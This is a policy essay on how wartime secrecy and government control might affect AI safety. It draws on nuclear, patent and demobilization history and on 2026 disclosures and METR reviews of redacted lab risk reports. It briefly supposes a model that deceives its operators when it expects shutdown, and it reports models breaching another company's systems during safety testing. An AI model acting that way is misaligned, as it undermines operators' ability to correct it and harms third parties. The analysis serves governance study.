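Outsiders can't judge how well the Pentagon tested Claude for its work in Iran, and a great-power war would create many more cases like this. Secrecy can make a technology more dangerous, because the people who handle it may not be told about its hazards and the people who might find errors may not see the work. It can also make the technology safer by slowing the spread of dangerous methods.

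### Four kinds of secrecy

| Kind | What it hides | From whom | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary silence | New findings | Everyone outside a circle of colleagues | Scientists, by agreement |
| Classification | Documents, data and results | Anyone without a security clearance | The government |
| Compartmentalization (giving each worker only the information that his or her own task requires) | The purpose of the work and other teams' results | Coworkers, including those with clearances | Managers and security officers |
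| Secrecy order on a patent | A private inventor's idea | Competitors, the public and foreign governments | The patent office |

Secrecy in nuclear physics was voluntary at first. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* recounts that after scientists in Germany discovered fission, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller feared that Germany would obtain enough uranium to make a weapon. In 1939 Szilard asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing on chain reactions. A French group refused, but by the summer of 1940 American physicists were holding back their papers.

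The results that physicists in the United States withheld included the finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it a good material for a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, decided graphite wouldn't work and relied on scarce heavy water from Norway. Withholding the result may have slowed the German program, though historians disagree about how much. At least one German physicist understood the problem of impurities, and the German army also considered cost.

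A halt in publication can reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Compartmentalization, or dividing up information, caused the most conflict inside the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan District's official history of Los Alamos, written by David Hawkins in 1946, describes this practice as normal military procedure. The scientists objected that physicists, chemists and engineers needed to talk freely, because they would have to solve problems together that nobody could foresee. Putting the laboratory on a remote mesa helped satisfy both sides, because secrets were less likely to leak through friends and professional contacts.

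In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman gives an example of what free discussion could achieve. Before moving to Los Alamos, he visited each research group in Chicago to learn about its work. One group had been working on a problem for three months. When a man explained the problem to him, Feynman suggested a different approach, and the man solved it in half an hour.

### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

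The plants at Oak Ridge enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Most of the workers did not know what the plants did. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*, Wilcox, a chemist who arrived in 1943, recalled that he and his colleagues had to call uranium by a code name, Tuballoy, or risk imprisonment.

According to Feynman, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant from Los Alamos and saw workers wheeling around large containers of uranium solution. They planned to do the same with highly enriched uranium. The army thought this was safe because it knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and expected never to have that much in one place.

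The army had overlooked the effect of water. Neutrons slow down when they hit the hydrogen in water, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but in a water solution, less than one kilogram can be enough. An accidental chain reaction could have killed nearby workers with radiation and closed part of the plant, though it would not have exploded like a bomb.

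Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect. Feynman found that the situation was worse than Segrè had reported, according to passages quoted in *Richard Phillips Feynman*, a blog post on Going Postal. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so storing boxes on both sides can be dangerous even if each store would be safe on its own.

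Feynman had orders not to tell the plant's staff about the danger. As he had been advised to do, he replied that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the staff knew. The army let him explain, and the engineers began to change how they stored and processed the uranium.

The official history of Los Alamos supports the background to Feynman's story, describing the same conflict between military secrecy and the need to share information. Wilcox's memories also fit, and the physics is correct. But nobody can say how close the plant came to an accident, and the dialogue depends on Feynman's memory about thirty years later, when he told the story to entertain an audience.

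Compartmentalization had caused the danger at Oak Ridge, and relaxing it was enough to fix the problem. Feynman told a limited number of engineers what they needed to know. Nothing had to be published, and the bomb stayed secret.

The nuclear program later shared safety knowledge more systematically without making all of it public. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Callihan, Ozeroff and colleagues, 1956) brought together specialists from Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos and the Rocky Flats weapons plant, and was apparently classified at first. Even so, an accident occurred in 1958, when enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation.

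A wartime AI project could repeat the mistake made at Oak Ridge. Suppose testing shows that a model sometimes deceives its operators when it expects them to shut it down. If the finding is secret, a contractor who connects the model to a logistics network may never hear of it. The contractor could follow every instruction and still build something dangerous, as the Oak Ridge staff nearly did.

### What rivals imagine

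In the fall of 1944, American scientists were still racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Germany had given up trying to build one for that war more than two years earlier, but its secrecy kept the Americans under pressure. They learned the truth that November, when an Allied team examined physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

American secrecy kept German leaders from knowing how far the Manhattan Project had got, so they saw no need to catch up. In race models, teams that can't see each other's progress may cut back less on safety, but hidden progress can also make an agreement to slow down harder to keep.

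The effect of secrecy on the pressure to race in AI would depend on what each government assumed about its rival's abilities. Several leading Chinese labs release models openly, so American officials can test them and estimate what those labs can do. If a war ended those releases, officials would have to guess. A low guess would reduce the pressure to race, but war planners tend to prepare for the worst case, so secrecy would probably increase it.

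Secrecy also keeps information from a project's own workers more effectively than from a determined enemy. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb while most people at Oak Ridge did not know what their plants made. Both spies worked at Los Alamos, where open discussion among scientists helped both the research and the spying. Security officers therefore had a real reason to compartmentalize information, even though doing so endangered Oak Ridge.

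### Patent secrecy orders in World War II

The best measurements of how wartime secrecy affects later research come from patents. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied a program Congress set up in July 1940 that let the US Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret for as long as national defense required. The office would not grant a patent while an order was in force, and applicants could not appeal. From 1941, anyone who disobeyed could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

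The patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. From 1942 to 1944, it ordered secrecy for between a quarter and a third of applications in the broad category that included radar. At the height of the war, it did so for more than half of the applications in some narrower fields, such as cryptography and synthetic rubber.

Comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones over 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. To get around this problem, Gross used the fact that the program ended suddenly, so someone who applied in 1940 might have to stay silent for five years, while someone who applied in early 1945 had to wait only months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, then checked whether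 the inventions hidden for longest did worse. He also examined more than 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not make secret.

Among companies without contracts from OSRD, the wartime research agency, long secrecy reduced later invention. Secret patents filed in 1945, which were hidden for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for differences between years. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but not hidden, which suggests that secrecy was the cause.

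The loss was mostly temporary. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by inventions three or four years later, but the gap then faded. Gross calls this a lost generation of follow-on invention rather than a permanent loss of ideas. But companies that received many secrecy orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect was still visible in 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts.

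Products based on secret patents also came to market late. Almost none of the new chemical terms from these patents appeared in DuPont's 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 they were about as common there as terms from other patents.

Gross found no detectable loss among OSRD contractors, who could ask for permission to share secret inventions with trusted organizations. This suggests that sharing within a closed group can avoid some of the damage from secrecy, but it doesn't prove it, because contractors also had government customers and other advantages.

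The secrecy orders kept inventions out of public view. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. But this doesn't show whether Germany or Japan would have gained much from reading the secret patents.

Gross measured the effect of secrecy on invention, and its effect on safety could be larger or smaller. For AI, a delay of three or four years would be serious, because developers replace their models several times in that period. A safety method that reached other labs that late might no longer suit the models they were building.

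During the war a single agency could have an invention placed under a secrecy order, but all four reviewing agencies had to agree before the Patent Office would lift it. Officials were cautious and seldom lifted orders one at a time. On August 30, 1945, they agreed to end all the orders on November 30, except those an agency asked to keep. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, about 7 percent of the total, mostly on nuclear energy.

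Congress created a permanent version of the program in 1951, with a right of appeal and secrecy orders that last one year unless an agency renews them. Between 2005 and 2015, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order for about one application in 5,000.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear secrecy in the United States lasted much longer, as Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021) explains. Scientists and officials had improvised the wartime rules, and many of the scientists hoped to return to open research. Congress instead made nuclear secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which also gave control of the program to a civilian commission.

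The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covers information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production and use of their materials, unless the government has released it. A document normally becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret", and in principle it can include an idea that a private citizen works out alone.

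The government tested that principle in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive* to stop the magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the law could stop such a writer from publishing.

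Permanent secrecy can hide harm as well as weapon designs. In April 1947 an official of the new Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to classify documents about human experiments if their release might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The commission had inherited the plutonium injection experiments described earlier, and it could have told the patients about them without helping anyone build a bomb.

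A "born secret" rule for AI could stop an independent researcher from publishing a dangerous flaw in a model. It would also be much harder to enforce than the nuclear rule. In 1946 a few government projects held most of the important knowledge about atomic bombs, whereas companies and universities in many countries already know how to train large AI models. A wartime government would more likely restrict particular models, training methods and test results.

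### The private White House framework

The US government began keeping some AI safety rules secret in 2026, when it was not at war with another great power. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, agreed to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order in June then called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking skills.

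Officials finished the framework that summer and discussed it with companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies. The framework was expected to cover confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to models, or whether they would include foreign governments.

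The hacking tests are also secret, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This is reasonable because a detailed test of hacking skills could teach hackers something, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well on them or to score just below the threshold.

Those reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the rules of the process. The White House could publish who decides, how long a review takes and what happens when a model fails, without helping hackers. Critics worry that a private rulebook might let Washington quietly decide which companies get a head start (Nolan, 2026). Smaller labs outside the process can't prepare for rules they haven't seen.

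A columnist for Semafor contrasted the arrangement with the safety testing of medicines and cars, which governments do not keep secret. Keeping the whole process secret gives the public little reason to trust it. But the columnist thought officials had little to hide so far, because the science of testing AI was as immature as aviation in the 1920s. If that is right, publishing the framework would do little harm, and outside researchers could help improve it.

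AI companies were still disclosing some accidents publicly that summer. Nolan reports that in August Meta became the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Because all three disclosed, other developers could see that the problem affected more than one lab and check their own test systems. In a war, officials might classify such an incident because it would show an enemy how to make an American model misbehave.

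### What METR could not publish

Companies also keep secrets from the public for commercial reasons. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company could remove any information not already public, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

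This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the cuts left other researchers with less information. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders could not try to determine which was right. Tadepalli, for example, had to make an assumption about how Anthropic divided its compute.

Companies may guard some kinds of evidence more closely than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of misbehaving AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence of how agents misbehave may be less useful to a competitor than evidence of how to do research faster. This is too little evidence to establish a pattern, though, and a wartime enemy would find both kinds useful.

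Readers of a public risk report can miss details given in the private version, as Anthropic's report illustrates. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

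METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of only the public version would have had a weaker basis for that judgment.

Outside reviewers can expose problems in secret evidence if they are allowed to publish their conclusions. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something important. A government that classified the same material could forbid reviewers from saying that anything was missing.

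### Which safety work could continue in secret

| Safety work | Under classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for hacking or weapons skills | Could mostly continue | Results may be dangerous to publish, and cleared specialists can do the tests |
| Fixing a known flaw in one model | Could continue | Only the model's developers and users need the details |
| Deciding whether a model is safe to use | Could continue with independent reviewers | Developers and commanders may want a quick approval |
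| Developing new ways to align or monitor models | Would suffer | Progress depends on many people testing and extending one another's work |
| Agreeing on limits with a rival | Would need some disclosure | Each side has to see enough to believe the danger and check compliance |

Independent review inside a secret program has worked before. In 1990 three physicists with clearances, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, examined the safety of US nuclear weapons for Congress. They recommended changes and published an unclassified report. A wartime AI project could give a similar group access to its models. This would partly answer Ord's objection that no outsiders checked the wartime calculations of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

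A small group of reviewers will miss more flaws than a large one. If each reviewer independently has a 20 percent chance of noticing a flaw, three reviewers will all miss it about half the time, while 20 will all miss it about 1 percent of the time. Real reviewers aren't independent, because people with the same training overlook the same things. A government could reduce this overlap by giving security clearances to people from different fields and companies, but it would probably exclude many foreign researchers.

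Research on new alignment methods is harder to keep open, because some of these methods also have military value and officials would be tempted to keep them secret. Sharing them among cleared American labs would limit the harm to safety in the United States, if AI research resembles the work of contractors for the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in World War II. Labs in China would still not get the methods, and an uncontrolled Chinese model could harm Americans too.

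Governments have sometimes shared safety ideas with a rival for this reason. In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton publicly described the coded locks that the United States was adding to its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, and they could describe the idea without revealing the design of the locks. An AI developer could likewise publish a way to detect deception without releasing the model it was tested on. But the United States and the Soviet Union were not fighting each other in 1962, and officials in a war would find even that much disclosure hard to approve.

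## Which wartime programs and controls ended after the war

Officials who gained power over AI companies during a war might keep it afterward. The argument's fifth premise depends on their keeping it, unless the war does irreversible harm before it ends. After twentieth-century wars, the US government gave up some wartime controls within months and kept others for decades.

Demobilization is the closing, return to private hands or transfer to civilian control of a wartime program or power. When a war ends, a government can do four things with such a program or power:

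- close it, so that the staff leave and the work stops or moves elsewhere
- return it to the private owners who had it before the war
- transfer it from the armed forces to civilian officials
- continue it for a new reason

These outcomes can overlap. A weapons program can pass from the army to civilians and still grow.

### Railroads, 1917–1920

President Wilson took over most of the country's railroads in December 1917, when freight cars were jamming the lines to the Atlantic ports. He used a 1916 law that let the president control transportation systems in wartime. The following March, the U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms in the Federal Control Act. The government would pay each railroad up to its average operating income for the three years before July 1917 and return its property in about the same condition. Control could last through the war and up to 21 months after the president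 proclaimed that a peace treaty had been ratified. Congress also declared the act emergency legislation that did not commit the country to any future policy on railroad ownership.

The government spent about $600 million on railroad improvements in 1918, on the legal ground that the war required them, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, could no longer use that reason after the armistice that November. He thought 21 months was too short to plan and carry out improvements to the whole system, so he asked for five years. Congress did not agree to that, or to buying the lines outright, as the railroad unions wanted.

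The Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21-month period for returning the railroads did not begin. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* explains that Congress therefore had to change the conditions for their return. But the 1918 act also let the president return them whenever he wished, and Wilson announced in December 1919 that he would. The *Transportation Act of 1920* ended federal control on March 1 of that year and gave regulators more power over the railroads.

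Martorelli (2024) calls the 26 months of federal control of the railroads reasonably successful but controversial, and notes that the government did not repeat the experiment in World War II. But Congress had left the 1916 law in place, and the government used it again on a smaller scale. President Roosevelt seized the railroads for three weeks in 1943 and 1944, and President Truman seized them for nearly two years during the Korean War. Both presidents were trying to prevent strikes, and they left the companies' managers in charge of daily operations.

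The government also kept some of its wartime transportation business. During the war it had acquired boats and barges to carry freight on rivers and canals. Congress transferred them to the secretary of war in 1920 and told him to keep the service running. The government didn't sell the barge line until 1953.

### Telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919

In July 1918, Congress authorized government control of the telephone and telegraph systems for the duration of the war. President Wilson put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge in a proclamation of July 22. The companies' managers would keep running the lines as usual unless Burleson ordered otherwise.

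Eighteen days after the armistice, Burleson tried to make government control permanent. In *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a statement drafted for Wilson, Burleson (1918) warned that control would end automatically once the peace treaty took effect, and urged Congress to extend it and buy the systems. His reasons had little to do with the war. He argued that other leading countries ran their own telephones, that it was wasteful for competing American companies to put up three or four lines of poles along the same road, and that telephones should serve everyone, as the Post Office did. He valued the Bell System, AT&T's telephone network, at about $1.2 billion, and thought savings on interest and dividends would cover the cost of buying all the companies in about 25 years.

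*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that some military leaders also wanted permanent government ownership. The idea still had support in Congress in early 1919. Many members of the House committee handling the question wanted a longer extension, though most favored returning the lines by the end of the year.

Burleson then lost nearly all his allies. Many people had expected government ownership to make calls cheaper, but he raised rates by about $50 million in total, mainly because wages and materials cost more. State regulators lost their power over local rates in June 1919, when the Supreme Court upheld his increases. Unions found it harder to bargain with the government than with the companies. The congressman who had sponsored the takeover said he owed the public an apology if government control meant higher rates.

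The telephone and telegraph companies lobbied hard to get their property back, and at the hearings in the summer of 1919 almost nobody outside the Post Office defended government control. Congress ended that control at midnight on July 31, exactly a year after it began. The Treasury paid the companies about $13 million to cover losses.

The takeover had lasting effects. AT&T kept a connection charge that Burleson had introduced as a war measure. When Burleson saw that he would lose the lines, he asked Congress to let telephone companies merge with regulators' approval, and Congress passed such a law in 1921. AT&T's share of the market rose from less than half in 1907 to 80 percent by 1934. Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson's policy of combining companies helped restore the monopoly. One year of government control can't account for all of that growth, but the case shows that a government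 can return an industry to private owners and leave it less competitive.

### Laboratories whose leaders planned to close them

Vannevar Bush intended OSRD, the wartime research agency, to close after World War II, but other officials worried about losing its scientists. In September 1944, a committee under Charles Wilson of General Electric recommended finding a way to keep the best of them interested in military research after the agency closed, according to a history from the National Academies Press. The committee proposed a research board for national security, but the board never received the money it needed.

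In November 1944, President Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush how the government could publish its wartime scientific findings as soon as military security allowed. Bush replied the next summer in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1945), which also proposed a new civilian agency to fund research in peacetime.

Bush closed OSRD, a civilian agency, in 1947 despite opposition from within it. He hoped this would make people see the need for a peacetime science agency, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Office of Scientific Research and Development*. OSRD's contracts passed to the Office of Naval Research, the National Institutes of Health and the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950, and by then the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission were paying for most federally funded physics at universities.

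The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which OSRD paid for, closed even faster. It opened in 1940 to develop radar, employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak, and shut at the end of 1945, four months after Japan surrendered. Some staff stayed a few months longer to write up what the laboratory had learned, and a commercial publisher released the results in 28 volumes. Engineers anywhere could then use methods that had been secret during the war.

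The Radiation Laboratory never reopened, but within six years of its closing the government was again paying MIT to work on military radar. In 1946, MIT started a smaller electronics laboratory with some of the same people and equipment, and the armed forces paid for much of its research. In 1951, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, MIT opened Lincoln Laboratory, which still operates, to develop air defenses for the US military.

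### The bomb program under civilian control

Atomic scientists campaigned in 1945 and 1946 against a bill that would have given military officers a large role in nuclear research, and they largely won. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a commission of five civilians, which took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants from the army at the start of 1947. The commission also owned all the country's fissionable material. It hired private companies to run the plants, but no company could own one.

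Weapons production grew enormously under civilian control. The United States had about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 18,000 in 1960.

Civilian control under the Atomic Energy Commission gave scientists a formal way to object. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet test, the commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Most of the commissioners also opposed it. President Truman heard their advice but feared that the Soviet Union might build the weapon first, and in January 1950 he ordered the work to continue.

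The American wartime atomic program had helped create its Soviet rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that without the American effort, Soviet spies would have had no secrets to steal and the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly. American leaders then continued their program because of the Soviet one.

### Signals intelligence and the Defense Production Act

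Signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of other countries' messages, shrank sharply in 1945 as most of its wartime staff went home. But on September 12, ten days after Japan's formal surrender, Truman approved continued cooperation with British codebreakers. The United States and Britain signed a lasting agreement in 1946, and Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952.

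The government also kept the access to private international telegrams that wartime censorship had given it. In August 1945, although censorship was ending, the army asked three telegraph companies to keep supplying copies. The companies worried that this was illegal but agreed after officials reassured them. Congress had never authorized the arrangement, so it had no end date, and it lasted until a Senate investigation exposed it in 1975.

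The Defense Production Act had end dates from the start. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Wage and price controls ended in early 1953, before the armistice. The power to requisition property lapsed that year too. Congress has repeatedly renewed the powers over contracts and supplies, and presidents have since used them for new purposes, including during the Cold War, natural disasters and the Covid-19 pandemic.

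### Which conditions explain the outcomes

A wartime program or power might be more likely to end if the law sets an end date, owners want their property back, no rival remains, it has little military value in peacetime, or leaders planned for it to close.

| Case | Outcome | End date | Owners wanted it back | Rival gone | Little military value | Planned closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Returned, 1920 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
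| Telephones and telegraphs | Returned, 1919 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| OSRD | Closed, 1947, but work continued elsewhere | No | No prior owner | No | No | Yes |
| Radiation Laboratory | Closed, 1945, but military radar research later resumed | No | No prior owner | No | No | Yes |
| Atomic bomb program | Transferred to civilians, 1947, then grew | No | No prior owner | No | No | No |
| Signals intelligence | Continued | No | No prior owner | No | No | No |
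| Defense Production Act | Some powers lapsed in 1953, others continue | Yes | For some powers | No | No | No |

The table is a simplification. For instance, American officials did not yet agree in 1945 that the Soviet Union was a rival, though most did by the time OSRD closed.

Legal end dates only partly explain when wartime controls ended. Under the original time limits, the US government could have controlled the telephones until its separate peace with Germany took effect in November 1921, and the railroads until August 1923. Both controls ended years earlier because politicians chose to end them. The Defense Production Act also has an end date, but Congress keeps renewing it.

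An end date still helps because it means that those who want to keep a control have to persuade Congress. Burleson needed a new law to keep control of the telephones after a peace treaty, so his opponents could expect to win if Congress did nothing. By July 1919 they had the votes to pass their own law ending his control, so they didn't have to wait for the treaty.

The evidence that ownership mattered is more direct. In 1920 Congress returned the railroads to their private owners, whose shareholders were asking for them back. It kept the river boats, which the government had acquired for itself and to which nobody else had a claim. Both were civilian transportation covered by the same law, and no rival threatened the country. Ownership was probably not the only reason for the difference, since Congress also hoped to encourage river shipping.

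Shippers, telephone customers and state officials had complaints about government control, so they, like the owners, stood to gain from the return to private control. Wage and price controls, which affected nearly everyone, also ended quickly. The surviving parts of the Defense Production Act usually affect only a few companies at a time, so most people don't notice them and rarely organize against them.

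The effects of a continuing rival and of military value are hard to separate, because after World War II the two usually appeared together. In 1945 officials lifted most wartime secrecy orders on patents but kept many of those on nuclear energy. The rival was the same in both cases, so the difference suggests that military value mattered by itself. Codebreaking suggests that having a rival mattered too. After World War I the United States kept a small codebreaking bureau, but Secretary of State Henry Stimson withdrew its funding in 1929. Codebreaking was as valuable to an army in 1929 as in 1946, but in 1929 the country had no obvious enemy. The army soon set up a replacement, so the work did not stop for long.

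Leaders' plans do more to explain which organizations closed than which work ended. For example, Bush could shut OSRD, but he couldn't stop the navy from funding physics. These comparisons point to ownership, rivalry and military value as explanations. However, seven American cases can't establish how much each factor matters, and the United States or its allies held the upper hand at the end of both world wars.

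### How the conditions apply to frontier AI

Congress could put an end date in any wartime law on AI. A calendar date would be safer than one tied to a peace treaty, because many wars end without a treaty. Korea has had only an armistice since 1953, and the powers that came with Truman's 1950 declaration of emergency lasted until 1978. Congress used another safeguard in a World War II bill on control of telephone and telegraph lines, reserving the right to end the president's powers early by a resolution that did not need his signature. The Supreme Court ruled against that kind of provision in 1983, so Congress would now probably need to pass a law to end such powers early, and the president could veto it.

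An end date also wouldn't stop any control that didn't depend on the law. A lab that voluntarily gave the government early access to its models could keep doing so after the war, as the telegraph companies did when they kept handing over telegrams.

Private ownership is the strongest reason to expect frontier AI to return to commercial control. AI companies earn money by selling their models widely, so they would lose customers under a wartime order to serve the armed forces first, and their investors would have a lot to lose. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that finance and the pursuit of profit separate AI from the Manhattan Project, and repeats a colleague's point that canceling the bomb would not have crashed the stock market. A long halt to commercial AI might crash it. Customers would also complain. In June, the government restricted Anthropic's models, which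 took them offline worldwide, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The restriction ended after 18 days, but there was no war to justify keeping it.

Companies might want to keep some wartime arrangements. AT&T wanted its lines back but was happy to keep the connection charge. AI companies might likewise demand the freedom to choose their customers while lobbying to keep military contracts, cheap electricity or protection from foreign competitors. If officials had merged several labs, the largest surviving company would have little reason to ask them to undo the merger.

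Ownership would also be less clear if the government had paid for new models. For example, it might pool chips from five companies and train a model in a federal data center with staff from all five. The companies could reclaim their chips, but none would have a clear claim to the model because, like the river boats, it would have no prewar owner. Officials could keep it unless a contract prevented it.

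The question of who controls AI built jointly by government and companies already arises in peacetime. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to build an AI platform for science with private partners. A column in the South China Morning Post contrasts it with the state-owned Manhattan Project and calls the US government a mere tenant. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the commercial terms are still undecided. In a war, such terms could determine who controls a model after the war, so companies would be wise to negotiate them before the work begins.

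China and the United States would probably still be rivals after a war between them. American officials have feared losing an AI race to China since 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the field by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Few ways of ending a war would remove that fear. After World War II the Allies occupied Germany and Japan and banned much of their military research, but neither the United States nor China could expect to occupy the other, because both have nuclear weapons. Each would probably rebuild and keep working on AI. An agreement that let each side check the other's data centers could reduce the pressure to keep wartime controls, but it would be hard to reach so soon after a war.

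Chinese controls might also last longer than American ones. Owners of Chinese AI companies can't easily sue the government or campaign against it, and officials have wide powers over them even in peacetime. If China kept its companies under wartime direction, American officials could cite that as a reason to do the same.

Frontier AI could return to private control after a war even if it still had great military value. The telephone system was also useful to the army, but after 1919 the army could buy service from AT&T, and it can buy most uses of AI in the same way. A government has a stronger reason to keep control when it wants to deny a technology to everyone else. It might therefore return ordinary chatbots and coding tools to the market while continuing to restrict models unusually good at hacking or designing weapons. This split would be hard to maintain, because the same model can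 be good at all of these things.

Planned closure is the condition that a government could most easily create. It could hire researchers on leave from their companies, so that they had jobs to return to, as OSRD and the Radiation Laboratory did with many researchers from universities. It could also decide in advance what to publish. But the history of OSRD suggests that it also matters where the work goes after a project closes. If a wartime AI project closed and its contracts passed to the NSA, it would be little easier for outsiders to examine its models.

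### How far the nuclear comparison carries over

Nuclear weapons are the most worrying precedent, because nuclear secrecy and weapons production outlasted the war by decades. They are also the comparison politicians use most often. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy off course, and that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of these comparisons: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

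Gibbons points out that only the president can order a US nuclear launch, whereas the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release a model. A released model does harm later, when people use it for attacks or fraud, rather than directly as a nuclear weapon does. Nothing in the nuclear field resembles releasing such a powerful tool to the public.

Three differences weaken the nuclear precedent for permanent government control of AI. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb program, so Congress only had to decide which officials should run it, whereas AI companies would ask for their businesses back. The government could also keep bombs from the public with almost no harm to the economy, but keeping frontier AI from the public would eliminate most of its commercial value. And if developers had released a model's weights before the war, the government could not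 take back every copy.

Gibbons's argument is also a reason to be cautious about returning control to the companies. People worry about the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons because one person could make a disastrous decision, and Gibbons sees a similar danger in leaving the release of powerful models to a few executives. If a wartime government had added outside review of releases, returning everything to the companies could remove a useful check. Returning the business but keeping the review might be safer than either full government control or a complete return to prewar conditions. The Transportation Act did something like this for railroads, returning them to their owners under stronger regulation.

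*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 scholarly works, concludes that historical analogies can inform policy even when the technologies are quite different. The decision on the hydrogen bomb is a good example, because it depended on how a president weighed expert advice against fear of a rival, and very little on how the weapon worked. Like Oppenheimer's committee, a civilian AI commission set up after a war could advise against building a more dangerous model, and the president could overrule it because China might build one first.

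## Why the date of the war matters, and how large the added risk is

Ending wartime powers after a war cannot undo a permanent mistake made during it. For example, the transfer of the atomic bomb program to civilians in January 1947 would not have helped if the first test, in July 1945, had ignited the atmosphere.

The same could happen with transformative AI. Like Gan's model of racing labs, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that the final stage of development takes 18 months at full speed. The United States fought in World War I for 19 months, and a war of that length could cover the entire final stage. Rules that officials meant to be temporary would then govern an event with permanent effects.

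### War well before transformative AI

If a war lasts from 2028 to 2030 and transformative AI arrives in 2040, weak testing and secrecy would have to last for ten years after the war to affect how developers build transformative AI, so the most important premise is that these practices persist. Whether they did would depend on the conditions that determined which earlier wartime controls ended.

Some effects could last without any law to preserve them. The two countries might still be too hostile to agree on limits, and the war might have changed which of them had more chips. But developers would have had years to learn from wartime accidents with weaker models.

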